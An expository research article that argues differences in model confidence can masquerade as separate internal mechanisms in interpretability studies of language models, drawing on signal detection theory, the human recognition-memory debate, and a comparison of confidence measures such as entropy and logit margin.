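# Model confidence as a confound in claims about separate internal mechanisms

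## Confidence, internal signals and claims of separate mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Many of its studies of language models make a *separate-mechanism claim*, which is a conclusion that two behaviours, or two signals inside the model, come from different internal computations. For example, a study might conclude that a model uses one computation to recall a fact and another to guess it, or that one signal tracks truth and another tracks certainty. A difference in confidence is often a simpler possible explanation. Language models carry a graded signal of confidence, and when confidence is high in one set of cases and low in the other, many measurements will differ between the two sets even if the same computation handles both. A *strength confound* is a difference in the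 amount of one graded signal that a researcher mistakes for a difference in kind.

### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe a standard layer as two additions. An attention module gathers information from other positions in the text and adds its output to the vector at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position by itself, then adds an output of its own. If h₍ℓ₋₁₎ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, the vector that leaves it is

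h₍ℓ₎ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the vector after the attention step. At any depth the running vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output are its *activations*.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", then "yes" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "no". This gap, the *yes–no logit difference*, measures how far a model leans toward either answer.

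*Token confidence* is confidence computed from these probabilities. The simplest measure is the probability of the answer token. *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Researchers compute each in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

Token confidence is a function of the residual stream at the last layer. A classifier that takes late activations as input can therefore use confidence, even if its designer meant it to detect something else.

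### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct. A linear probe computes its score from a weighted sum of the activations. The usual measure of success is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may have found another feature that correlates with the property.

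The weights of a linear probe define a *direction*, a line in activation space along which the property varies. Researchers also find directions by subtracting the average activation of one set of cases from the average of another. The resulting direction reflects every average difference between the two sets, including any difference in confidence. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

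To learn whether a signal affects the output, a researcher has to change it. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv. *Patching* replaces activations in one run with activations from another. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all three on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind. Steering at the line break just after the model's answer raised or lowered its stated confidence. For the patching test, they first replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced stated confidence to its lowest class. They then restored the original activation at that line break alone, and stated confidence partly recovered. For the ablation, they replaced the same activation with the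 mean from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the confidence reports.

If patching an activation restores a behaviour, that is evidence that the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and if ablating a part of the model removes the behaviour, that is evidence that the part is necessary. A null result is weaker evidence, because a model can hold the same information in several places and may use a second copy in place of the first.

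### Three things "separate" can mean

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from explaining what it does, and from explaining how several components depend on one another. A claim of separate mechanisms can be made at any of these levels, and the evidence it needs depends on the level.

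The weakest reading of a claim of separate mechanisms is *different information*, meaning that the activations carry two signals and knowing one doesn't determine the other. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a claim of this sort. It trained one probe for whether an answer was correct and another for whether the model would later commit to the answer or abstain, and found that the two directions were roughly perpendicular. The angle alone is weak evidence, because the outputs of two perpendicular probes can still have a large covariance. That covariance is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the probe weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The study adds support by plotting individual trials, which fell into all four combinations of correct or incorrect and commit or abstain about as they would if the two were independent.

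The two kinds of information often coincide too closely to separate with an ordinary dataset. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) points out that an answer's correctness usually matches the model's own judgement of whether it is correct. A probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers could have learned to detect either one.

A stronger claim is that the two jobs use *different components*, meaning distinct layers, attention heads or MLPs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes this claim about *concept injection*, in which researchers steer a model with a concept's vector and ask whether it notices an injected thought. The paper reports that *detection* (saying that a thought was injected) and *identification* (naming the thought) depend on distinct circuits in different layers. A circuit is a set of components and the connections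 between them. The natural way to test such a claim is to damage one circuit at a time. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) hypothesizes that disrupting the recall circuits should impair factual retrieval and leave reasoning intact, and that disrupting the reasoning circuits should do the reverse.

The third reading is *different causal routes*, where information reaches the output by two paths that may share many components. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is false. They blocked attention from later positions to the key words of the question. They classed a case as question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction, and otherwise as answer-anchored, meaning that the evidence came from the answer's own text.

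None of the three readings implies the others. Different information does not require different components, because one layer can carry many independent signals. Separate components can also carry the same information, as when two attention heads in different layers both pass on the same confidence signal.

### Recalled or guessed: an invented example

Suppose a researcher collects 200 correct answers from a model and labels each one "recalled" if the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and "guessed" if it doesn't. There are 100 of each. Token confidence averages 95% for the recalled answers and is always at least 85%, while for the guesses it averages 40% and is at most 70%. A linear probe on a middle layer tells the two groups apart with 98% accuracy, and the researcher claims that the model has an internal signature of recall.

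A rule that ignores the activations and labels every answer above 80% confidence "recalled" would be 100% accurate, so the probe may have learned only to detect confidence. This dataset cannot show whether it did, because no recalled answer has the same confidence level as any guess. A better test would compare a recalled answer and a guess that both have 60% confidence, since only a probe that detects recall should score them differently.

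Confidence can also confound interventions. Steering along the "recall" direction will make the model more confident in its answers, which is expected whether the direction represents recall or only confidence. Patching can show a difference between recalled answers and guesses just because they start at different probabilities. Suppose corrupting the question lowers the answer's probability to 5% in both groups, and restoring one layer recovers half of the loss. A typical recalled answer rises from 5% to 50%, a gain of 45 points, while a typical guess rises from 5% to 22.5%, a gain of 17.5 points. On a chart of raw effects, the layer looks about two and a half times as important for recall, although it recovered the same fraction of the loss in both groups.

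Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, ran a real study much like this on three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They classed a prediction as a guess if confidence was low, meaning that the answer was among the model's top three predictions for only one wording of the query. They classed it as exact recall if the answer was in the top three for at least five wordings, was correct, concerned a well-known subject, and showed no sign of a shortcut such as inferring a nationality from a name. They then traced which activations restored the prediction, and found that exact recall depended on mid-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, whereas guesses depended on late layers at the last token of the prompt.

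They divided each effect by the probability that the corruption had removed, which avoids the arithmetical error. They also included a third group, made up of answers produced by shortcuts about people and places that do not exist. These answers passed the same five-wordings test as exact recall but lacked the mid-layer peak, so consistency across wordings cannot by itself explain that peak. Token probability could still explain it. Saynova and colleagues note that the exact-recall cases generally had higher prediction confidence, and that their results changed depending on whether they drew high-probability or low-probability predictions from each group. The low-probability draw showed larger effects at the last token, which is where guesses had stood out. They leave open whether their way of detecting confident predictions needs improvement or whether models behave qualitatively differently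 when probability is low.

Evidence that a probe has found more than confidence depends partly on the baselines it is compared with. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes for the correctness of computer code with scores taken directly from the output probabilities. In DiffuCoder, the probe reached an AUC of 0.842, and token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, reached 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 0.677, below the 0.703 reached by the log-probability of the completed code.

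*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how a weaker comparison would have made a probe look better. The probe predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. It beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 and one based on the model's written reasoning by 0.16, but it beat a fitted entropy score by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. The probe's success is therefore not evidence of a signal beyond uncertainty, although the interval, based on 135 families of problems, is too wide to show that the probe and entropy carry the same information.

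### Common cause, step on the path, or part of the thing itself

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the general form of this problem. *Principles of confounder selection* describes a *confound* as a third factor that differs between the groups being compared and is also related to the outcome. The standard remedy is to compare the groups within strata, which are sets of cases where the third factor has the same value. Whether this remedy is right for confidence depends on how confidence is causally related to the groups and the outcome.

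Confidence may be a common cause. In the hypothetical study, a confident model tends to repeat its answer when the question is reworded, so confidence helps determine the answer's group. Confidence also affects the activations that the probe receives. In that case, the researcher should control for confidence. The *residual signal* is whatever the probe still predicts among answers of equal confidence.

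Confidence may instead be a step on the causal path. Suppose researchers are testing whether knowing a fact makes a model less likely to abstain, and knowing works by raising confidence. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls such a variable a mediator, because the path through it is part of the effect under study. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, warns that controlling for a mediator biases the estimate of the total effect.

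*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, after controlling for two measures of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUC of 0.51, which is close to chance. Correctness could still be related to abstention through confidence, since confidence was somewhat related to correctness (an AUC of 0.62). But the result is evidence against a further route that bypasses confidence. Many claims of separate mechanisms assert such a route, so controlling for confidence is an appropriate way to test them even if confidence is a mediator.

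Controlling for confidence can also create a correlation between unrelated things. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, having one makes the other less likely. Similarly, if a familiar name and a plainly worded question each raise confidence, then among answers with exactly 70% confidence, unfamiliar names will tend to come with plainer questions. A probe for name familiarity will then appear to predict how plainly the question is worded.

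Confidence is hardest to control for when it is part of what is being studied. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) treats the log-probabilities of answer tokens as a measure of how strongly the model retrieves a fact from its parameters. If recall is just strong retrieval, then matching recalled answers with equally confident guesses removes most of what distinguishes recall from guessing, and leaves weak memories to compare with unusually strong guesses. Statistical adjustment can't fix this. Researchers have to specify what recall involves besides strength, perhaps a dependence on the particular subject named in the question, and test for that. Otherwise, they should claim only that recall and guessing differ in degree.

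### Three groups of published claims

The problem takes a different form in each of three lines of recent work, the first of which compares stated confidence with token probability. Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just after an answer explain variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities do not. They concluded that the model does more than read off those probabilities when it evaluates its answer. Stated confidence and token probability are both kinds of confidence, so the dispute is over whether they share a source.

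The second claim is that there are two truthfulness pathways. Luo and colleagues report that the question-anchored cases have higher answer accuracy and tend to involve more popular entities than the answer-anchored ones. One would also expect a model to be more confident under those conditions.

The third group consists of reports of injected thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time, given a suitable layer and injection strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald's replication in open models, found that models often detect that something is unusual but name the wrong concept, which is evidence that detection and identification are separable. Confidence can confound these reports because a model reports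 detection by answering "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's lean towards "yes" grew by almost exactly as much on these questions as on the question about injected thoughts.

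## How one graded signal can look like two processes

Detecting an injected concept and naming it could require separate mechanisms, or both could depend on one signal that must be stronger for naming than for detection. If they share a signal, anything that strengthens it will improve both abilities, but rarely by the same amount, and a researcher may mistake the unequal gains for evidence of two mechanisms. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers make decisions from noisy evidence, can be used to calculate how unequal the gains will be.

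### Strength, noise and thresholds

Each trial of an experiment gives the observer some evidence, which signal detection theory treats as a single number, the *strength*. Noise makes strength vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. In the standard model, strength follows a normal distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Its mean is 0 on trials without a signal and some higher value, μ, on trials with one. The observer answers "yes" whenever strength exceeds a threshold, c. The probability of a "yes" on a signal trial is then

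P(yes) = Φ(μ − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If μ is 1.5 and the threshold is 1, the observer says "yes" on 69% of signal trials (the hit rate) and on 16% of trials without a signal (the false-alarm rate). If the observer becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 2, the hit rate falls to 31% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, although the evidence is as good as before. To measure the quality of the evidence separately from caution, researchers compute d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ. With the threshold at 1, d′ is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. With the threshold at 2, it is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 again. A researcher who has only the hit rate cannot tell whether a manipulation has strengthened the signal or lowered the threshold.

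### Two thresholds on one variable

Here, the same strength determines two responses. The observer detects something when strength exceeds 1.0 and names it when strength exceeds 2.0. A real naming task would also need information about which thing is present, but the example leaves this out to show the effect of strength alone.

| Mean strength | Detection (needs 1.0) | Naming (needs 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
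| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 69% |

Raising the mean from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 38 percentage points to detection and 24 to naming. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 adds 24 points to detection and 38 to naming. The gains differ because Φ is steepest where the mean equals the threshold, so detection rises fastest when the mean is near 1 and naming when it is near 2. A researcher who had produced the first increase by showing the stimuli for longer and the second by making them sharper would naturally conclude that exposure time mainly affects detection and sharpness mainly affects naming, even though both changes raised the same variable by the same amount.

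Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of the manipulation depends on which response the researcher measures. Whether the interaction appears also depends on the scale. If the researcher converts the percentages to z-scores, detection runs −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and naming runs −1.5, −0.5, 0.5. Each step adds 1 to both, so the interaction disappears. Log-odds, the scale of logistic regression, remove only most of it. The first step adds 1.61 to detection and 1.83 to naming, and the second adds 1.83 to detection and 1.61 to naming. With enough trials, a logistic regression would therefore find a significant interaction in data that a single variable had produced.

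Floor and ceiling effects make one graded signal look even more like two processes. When the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, detection rises from 16% to 31%, while naming rises from 2% to 7%. A researcher running 100 trials per condition would probably find the change in detection and miss the change in naming. When the mean rises from 3 to 4, naming rises from 84% to 98%, while detection, already near its ceiling, rises from 98% to 99.9%. Each result looks like a *single dissociation*, in which a manipulation changes one response but not the other. A researcher who ran both experiments might even report a *double dissociation*, in which one manipulation affects only detection and another affects only naming.

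A reversal, where a change raises one response and lowers the other, is better evidence for a second variable. A single strength with fixed thresholds cannot produce a reversal, because both responses rise with strength. Researchers can look for reversals with a state-trace plot, which sets one outcome against the other. But a shift in a threshold can also produce a reversal. Suppose a manipulation raises mean strength from 1.5 to 2 and also makes the observer more cautious about naming, so that the naming threshold moves from 2 to 3. Detection then rises from 69% to 84% while naming falls from 31% to 16%. The false-alarm rate for naming would also drop, but only from 2% to 0.1%, so a researcher would need many trials without a signal to notice.

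The same problem arises when researchers sort trials by response and compare what happens inside the system. At a mean strength of 1.5, the observer misses the signal on 31% of trials, detects it without naming it on 38%, and names it on 31%. Average strength in these groups is 0.36, 1.50 and 2.64, so any internal quantity that follows strength will differ between them. An instrument that registers only the amount by which strength exceeds 2 would average 0 on missed trials, 0 on trials with detection alone, and 0.64 on trials with naming. Researchers could mistake this pattern for evidence of a separate component responsible for naming.

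### The dispute over recognition memory

Researchers have argued about this problem longest in the study of human recognition memory, the ability to tell that one has met a person, word or object before. Sometimes people recall details of the earlier encounter, and sometimes a face is familiar but no details come to mind. Dual-process theorists attribute these experiences to two processes. *The Medial Temporal Lobe and Recognition Memory* (Eichenbaum, Yonelinas and Ranganath, 2007) describes *recollection* as memory of a stimulus in the context of other information from the same experience, and *familiarity* as a sense of having met its features before. In an influential model by Yonelinas, recollection either happens and brings high confidence or does not happen, whereas familiarity comes in degrees.

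Single-process theorists accept that recollection and familiarity feel different but hold that they rest on one kind of evidence. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* (Kwon, Rugg and colleagues, 2023) explains that, on this view, recollection reflects a stronger memory signal and familiarity a weaker one. As in the two-threshold example, a person calls an item old when its strength passes the lower threshold and has the experience of remembering it when its strength passes the higher one.

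Wixted and Squire, two of the best-known critics of the dual-process research, accept the psychological distinction between recollection and familiarity in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory* (2010). But they deny that the two processes depend on separate structures within the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain.

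Much of the evidence comes from the *remember/know procedure*. People study a list and then see a mixture of old and new items. For each item they call old, they say "remember" if they can recollect something about the first encounter, such as a thought they had, and "know" if the item is only familiar. Other studies test memory for source. For example, people might hear some words in a male voice and others in a female voice, and later say which voice spoke each word. Researchers usually count a correct answer as recollection and a recognised word assigned to the wrong voice as familiarity. The source test has the advantage of an objective answer, but it can miss recollection, because someone who has forgotten the voice may still recollect something else about the word.

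Behaviour alone has not settled the question, because each side has models that fit the same data. One example is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a curve that researchers build from confidence ratings. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. In Yonelinas's model, a lopsided curve indicates recollection. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the medial temporal lobe, tend to produce symmetrical curves where healthy people produce lopsided ones. Dual-process researchers took this to mean that the patients had lost recollection and kept familiarity.

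The patients also had weaker memories, and in healthy people the curve becomes more symmetrical as memory weakens. Wixted and Squire describe an experiment that equalised performance by giving the patients less to learn. After studying 50 words, the patients produced a symmetrical curve. After studying only 10, they performed about as well as healthy people who had studied 50, and their curve was just as lopsided. This is good evidence that the original difference in shape came from the difference in memory strength. It doesn't establish what makes a curve lopsided, because signal detection theory offers another explanation, that old items may vary more in strength than new ones. Yonelinas (2022) still regards ROCs as necessary for separating the processes, while Wixted and Squire argue that recollection comes in degrees and that the estimates from his model are therefore invalid.

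### Recollection or strength in the hippocampus?

Brain imaging seemed to offer a solution. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Eldridge (2000) used fMRI during memory retrieval and found that activity in the hippocampus increased only when people consciously recollected the learning episode, not when they recognised an item by familiarity or failed to recognise it. Other studies linked familiarity to the perirhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. Together, these results supported the claim that the hippocampus is responsible for recollection and the perirhinal cortex for familiarity.

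Mayes, Montaldi and other researchers have proposed a computational reason for this division. In their account, the hippocampus stores similar episodes in distinct patterns, so a cue can bring back the details of one. The neighbouring cortex amplifies what similar stimuli have in common, which lets it register how well a new stimulus matches what is in memory. On this view, the two structures would perform different functions even when the resulting memories were equally strong.

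Squire, Wixted and colleagues objected that the comparisons had confounded the kind of memory with its strength. People make "remember" judgements with higher confidence and accuracy than "know" judgements, and they are more confident that an item is old when they get its source right. In *Activity in both hippocampus and perirhinal cortex predicts the memory*, Schrager and Kirwan tested the two accounts by relating activity during learning to the strength of later memory. In both regions, activity rose steadily with later confidence. If the hippocampus responds to strength, it will be more active for recollected items whether or not it has any special role in recollection.

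Anyone who raises this objection must also explain why so many studies found no hippocampal response to familiar items. Wixted and Squire suggest that fMRI may fail to register hippocampal activity when memory is weak, in which case it would behave like the instrument that reads 0, 0 and 0.64. Recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients offer some support. Certain neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala responded most when patients recognised an item and knew its source, less when they recognised it without knowing the source, and least when they had forgotten it. A dual-process theorist could still attribute the intermediate response to recollection of some other detail.

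### Comparing memories of equal strength

Kirwan, Wixted and Squire (2008), in *Activity in the Medial Temporal Lobe Predicts Memory Strength*, separated the two variables by holding one constant. Participants studied words in one of two contexts while in the scanner. Later they rated on six-point scales how sure they were that each word was old and how sure they were of its context. To isolate item memory, the researchers analyzed only words for which participants had the lowest confidence about the context and were near chance at choosing it. Among these words, activity in both the hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex rose with later confidence that the word was old. When the researchers instead held item confidence at its maximum and let source memory vary, the activity that varied with source memory was in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

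Wais, Squire and Wixted (2010), in *In Search of Recollection and Familiarity Signals in the Hippocampus*, applied a similar idea at retrieval. Participants gave a rating of 4, 5 or 6 to items they judged old. Most items with a correct source judgement had ratings of 5 or 6, and most with an incorrect one had ratings of 4 or 5, so the researchers dropped the 4s. The hippocampus was more active for the remaining items than for forgotten ones, and by a similar amount whether the source judgement was right or wrong. Wais (2011), in *Hippocampal signals for strong memory when associative memory is available*, reached a compatible result with pairs of items. High-confidence items raised hippocampal activity whether or not people remembered the pairing.

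Dropping the weakest ratings narrows the gap in strength but may not close it, because the items with correct sources may still include more 6s. Smith, Wixted and Squire (2011), in *The Hippocampus Supports Both Recollection and Familiarity When Memories Are Strong*, noted that earlier attempts at matching had left such differences. They used 16 volunteers, 360 nouns and a confidence scale from 1 to 20, which allowed finer matching. They compared "remember" and "know" judgements with the same confidence and accuracy. The hippocampus was equally active for both, and less active for weaker "know" judgements. In the remember/know procedure, people report recollection of any kind, so this design also reduces the worry that they had forgotten the source but recollected something else.

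Studies of patients also support the strength account. If damage to the hippocampus removes recollection and spares familiarity, patients should often feel certain that they have seen something without being able to say where. Wixted and Squire describe a test in which five patients studied lists of 25 words and had this experience no more often than healthy people, and if anything less often. In another study, seven patients were about equally impaired, relative to healthy people, on free recall, which depends on recollection, and on recognition, to which familiarity also contributes (average z-scores of −1.83 and −1.91). A study of 56 patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen reported that recognition was less impaired than recall, but that result depended on one aberrant score among 55 healthy controls. Without that score, the patients' z-scores were −0.68 for recall and −0.59 for recognition,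 which did not differ significantly.

### The dual-process replies

Dual-process researchers also matched strength, and several of their studies still found a difference between recollection and familiarity. In *Material Specificity Drives Medial Temporal Lobe Familiarity But Not Hippocampal Recollection* (2016), Kafkas, Migo and colleagues showed people 270 pictures of objects, faces and scenes, then tested them in the scanner on those pictures and 135 new ones. Participants rated familiarity as weak, moderate or strong. They were told not to try to recollect anything, but to press a separate button if they recollected something anyway. In the 17 people whose data the researchers analysed, the hippocampus responded to recollection for all three kinds of picture and to familiarity for none. The difference remained when they compared recollection with equally accurate familiarity. An earlier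 strength-matched study, *Familiarity and recollection produce distinct eye movement, pupil and medial temporal lobe* (2012), also found differences in pupil size and eye movements.

These experiments matched accuracy, the share of "old" responses that were correct. Participants could report familiarity at three levels of confidence but had only one button for recollection, so equal accuracy did not guarantee equal confidence. The material may also matter, since Smith and colleagues used words and Kafkas and colleagues used pictures.

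Mayes, Montaldi and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Amount, not strength of recollection, drives hippocampal activity*. Their 17 participants studied 90 words in three blocks. At test, participants saw the first three letters of each word, tried to recall the word, and rated their confidence. They also reported when anything else about the study episode came to mind. When they recalled only the word, hippocampal activity did not increase as confidence and accuracy rose. It did increase when they also recollected something else about the episode, although accuracy was no higher than for recall of the word alone.

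The result is a problem for the idea that hippocampal activity simply reflects memory strength, but it does not establish that the hippocampus performs a distinct kind of process. People can recollect more or less, and an experiment can match confidence without matching how much they recollect, so any remaining difference may still be one of degree. Researchers who match a language model's answers on confidence face the same difficulty, since equally confident answers may draw on different amounts of information.

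In a separate test of word familiarity, Mayes and colleagues found that hippocampal activity did rise with accuracy, though only at a threshold uncorrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest that people had recollected some associations of the words and misreported this as familiarity. Words have strong associations that are easy to recall, so this would explain both the results of Smith and colleagues and the absence of a familiarity response with pictures. It also makes the dual-process claim harder to refute, because any hippocampal response to familiarity could be attributed to recollection that people misreport. Researchers therefore need an independent way to detect such recollection.

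### Where the debate stands

*Brain activity patterns underlying memory confidence* (Wynn and Nyhus, 2022) reviews how activity in memory regions changes with confidence. Of the 19 hippocampal findings at retrieval, 11 showed a sharp rise only for items that people confidently called old or recollected, and only 3 showed a steady increase. We would expect the sharp rise if recollection either happens or does not, but it would also appear if hippocampal activity followed memory strength and fMRI missed the weaker responses. Four other findings are hard to explain with a simple strength account, because activity was high both for items that people confidently called old and for items that they confidently called new. The count has limits because studies used different scales and the reviewers had to make some subjective choices about which pattern a result fitted.

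In electrical recordings from the scalp, recognition produces a mid-frontal response about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus and a parietal response, further back on the head, at about 500 to 800 milliseconds. Kwon and colleagues treat a crossover as support for two processes, where the mid-frontal response differs more between unrecognised and familiar items and the parietal response differs more between familiar and recollected items. But the two-threshold example produces the same crossover from one variable, with detection in place of the mid-frontal response and naming in place of the parietal one. The different timing and location suggest that different groups of neurons produce the two responses, though those neurons could still receive the same strength signal and respond to different ranges of it.

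Patients with damage to different brain structures provide a more demanding test. *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* (2021) reports on MH, a patient with a perirhinal cortex lesion that appeared to spare the hippocampus. MH had poor familiarity and normal recollection, and did worse on familiarity but better on recollection than patients with hippocampal damage. A single strength with common thresholds could not produce this reversal. *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted* (2013) describes a similar contrast. Another patient, NB, lost familiarity after surgery that removed perirhinal and nearby entorhinal cortex, while epilepsy patients who had a more standard operation lost recollection.

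Such patients are rare, and people differ in these abilities before any injury. Wixted and Squire note that 2 of 14 healthy people in one experiment scored unusually well on a test that relies on familiarity but only about average on one that depends more on recollection. The study of MH partly addresses this by relating performance to the amount of damage across patients. Hippocampal volume uniquely predicted recollection. However, familiarity was associated with the volume of the parahippocampal cortex rather than the perirhinal cortex, and the patients with hippocampal damage were also worse than healthy people on familiarity. The results therefore favour two processes but cast doubt on the usual account of where familiarity arises.

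Recent papers still disagree about the anatomy. *The amygdala is not necessary for the familiarity aspect of recognition memory* (2023) concludes that the balance of evidence supports functionally separable processes, but lists at least three major competing hypotheses about the brain basis of familiarity. *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* (2026) presents the traditional division, in which selective hippocampal damage impairs recollection and spares familiarity. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (2026) notes that damage to the medial temporal lobe as a whole can impair both, though it affects familiarity less. The evidence for two processes is now stronger than the evidence that recollection depends on the hippocampus alone and familiarity on the perirhinal cortex. Matching on strength has not resolved whether the hippocampus contributes to familiarity.

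## Choosing and measuring the confidence to be controlled

Memory researchers found that matching two groups on accuracy does not always match them on confidence. Researchers who study language models have more measures of confidence to choose from, at least seven, and two answers that match on one measure can differ on another.

### Measures from one next-token distribution

Three measures come from the probabilities a model gives to its possible next tokens, written p₁, p₂, and so on from largest to smallest.

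The *highest token probability*, p₁, does not reflect how the remaining probability divides among the alternatives. In multiple-choice tasks, researchers often apply the softmax only to the option tokens, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. This also leaves out any probability on other tokens. If a model gives 8% to option A, 2% to option B and 90% to the start of a refusal, its confidence in A comes out at 80%.

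*Entropy* is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and log₂ K when K tokens are equally likely. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) turns it into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. Entropy does not depend on which answer the model gives. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, computes entropy over the whole vocabulary, which adds uncertainty about wording. For example, a model that is sure of the answer "Paris" but might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It" has high entropy.

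The *logit margin* is z₁ − z₂, the gap between the two highest logits, which equals ln(p₁/p₂). (Some papers use "margin" for p₁ − p₂.) The logit margin ignores all lower logits. Unlike a probability, it has no upper limit, so it can differ widely between answers whose probabilities look equal. With two options, a margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% and a margin of 10 to 99.995%. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues found that the option probabilities of instruction-tuned models often cluster near 1.

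When a model has only two possible answers, all three measures put its answers in the same order. With four options they need not:

| Answer | Option probabilities | Highest probability | Entropy (bits) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50%, 48%, 1%, 1% | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.04 |
| Y | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 0.55 | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Z | 60%, 36%, 2%, 2% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

From most to least confident, the order is Z, Y, X by highest probability; X, Z, Y by entropy; and Y, Z, X by logit margin. Entropy and logit margin give opposite orders. A researcher who matched on entropy would pair X with Z, although X is split almost evenly between two options and Z is not.

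Calibration can also change how items rank by confidence. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of questions. Dividing by 2 lowers Y's highest probability from 55% to 39% but X's only from 50% to 44%, so X then ranks above Y.

### Measures of a whole answer

Most answers have more than one token. The *probability of the whole answer* is the product of its token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This product falls with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer scores 73% and a ten-token answer 35%. To remove this effect, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, exp((1/m) Σ ln pᵢ), where m is the number of tokens. But the geometric mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters.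 If a model gives 30% to the first token of a name and 99% to each of the nine tokens that complete it, the score is 88%. Both measures also score each wording separately, so the probability of a single answer may be split between "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

*Agreement among samples* avoids the problem of wording if the researcher groups answers by meaning. The researcher asks the same question n times and divides the number of answers in the largest group by n. *Semantic entropy* uses the same groups but computes −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard grouping method, which puts two answers together if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. Agreement does not separate high levels of confidence well. A model that gives an answer 95% of the time has about a 60%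 chance of giving it in all of ten samples, and will then look the same as a model that is completely certain. Both measures also depend on the sampling temperature and on the model that groups the answers.

### Measures that ask the model

To obtain the *probability given to "true"*, a researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also tests a version that counts how often the model replies "True" over repeated samples. The measure mixes the model's judgement of the answer with any general tendency to answer "True". It also comes from a second run that includes the finished answer as input, so it may reflect information that was absent when the model first answered.

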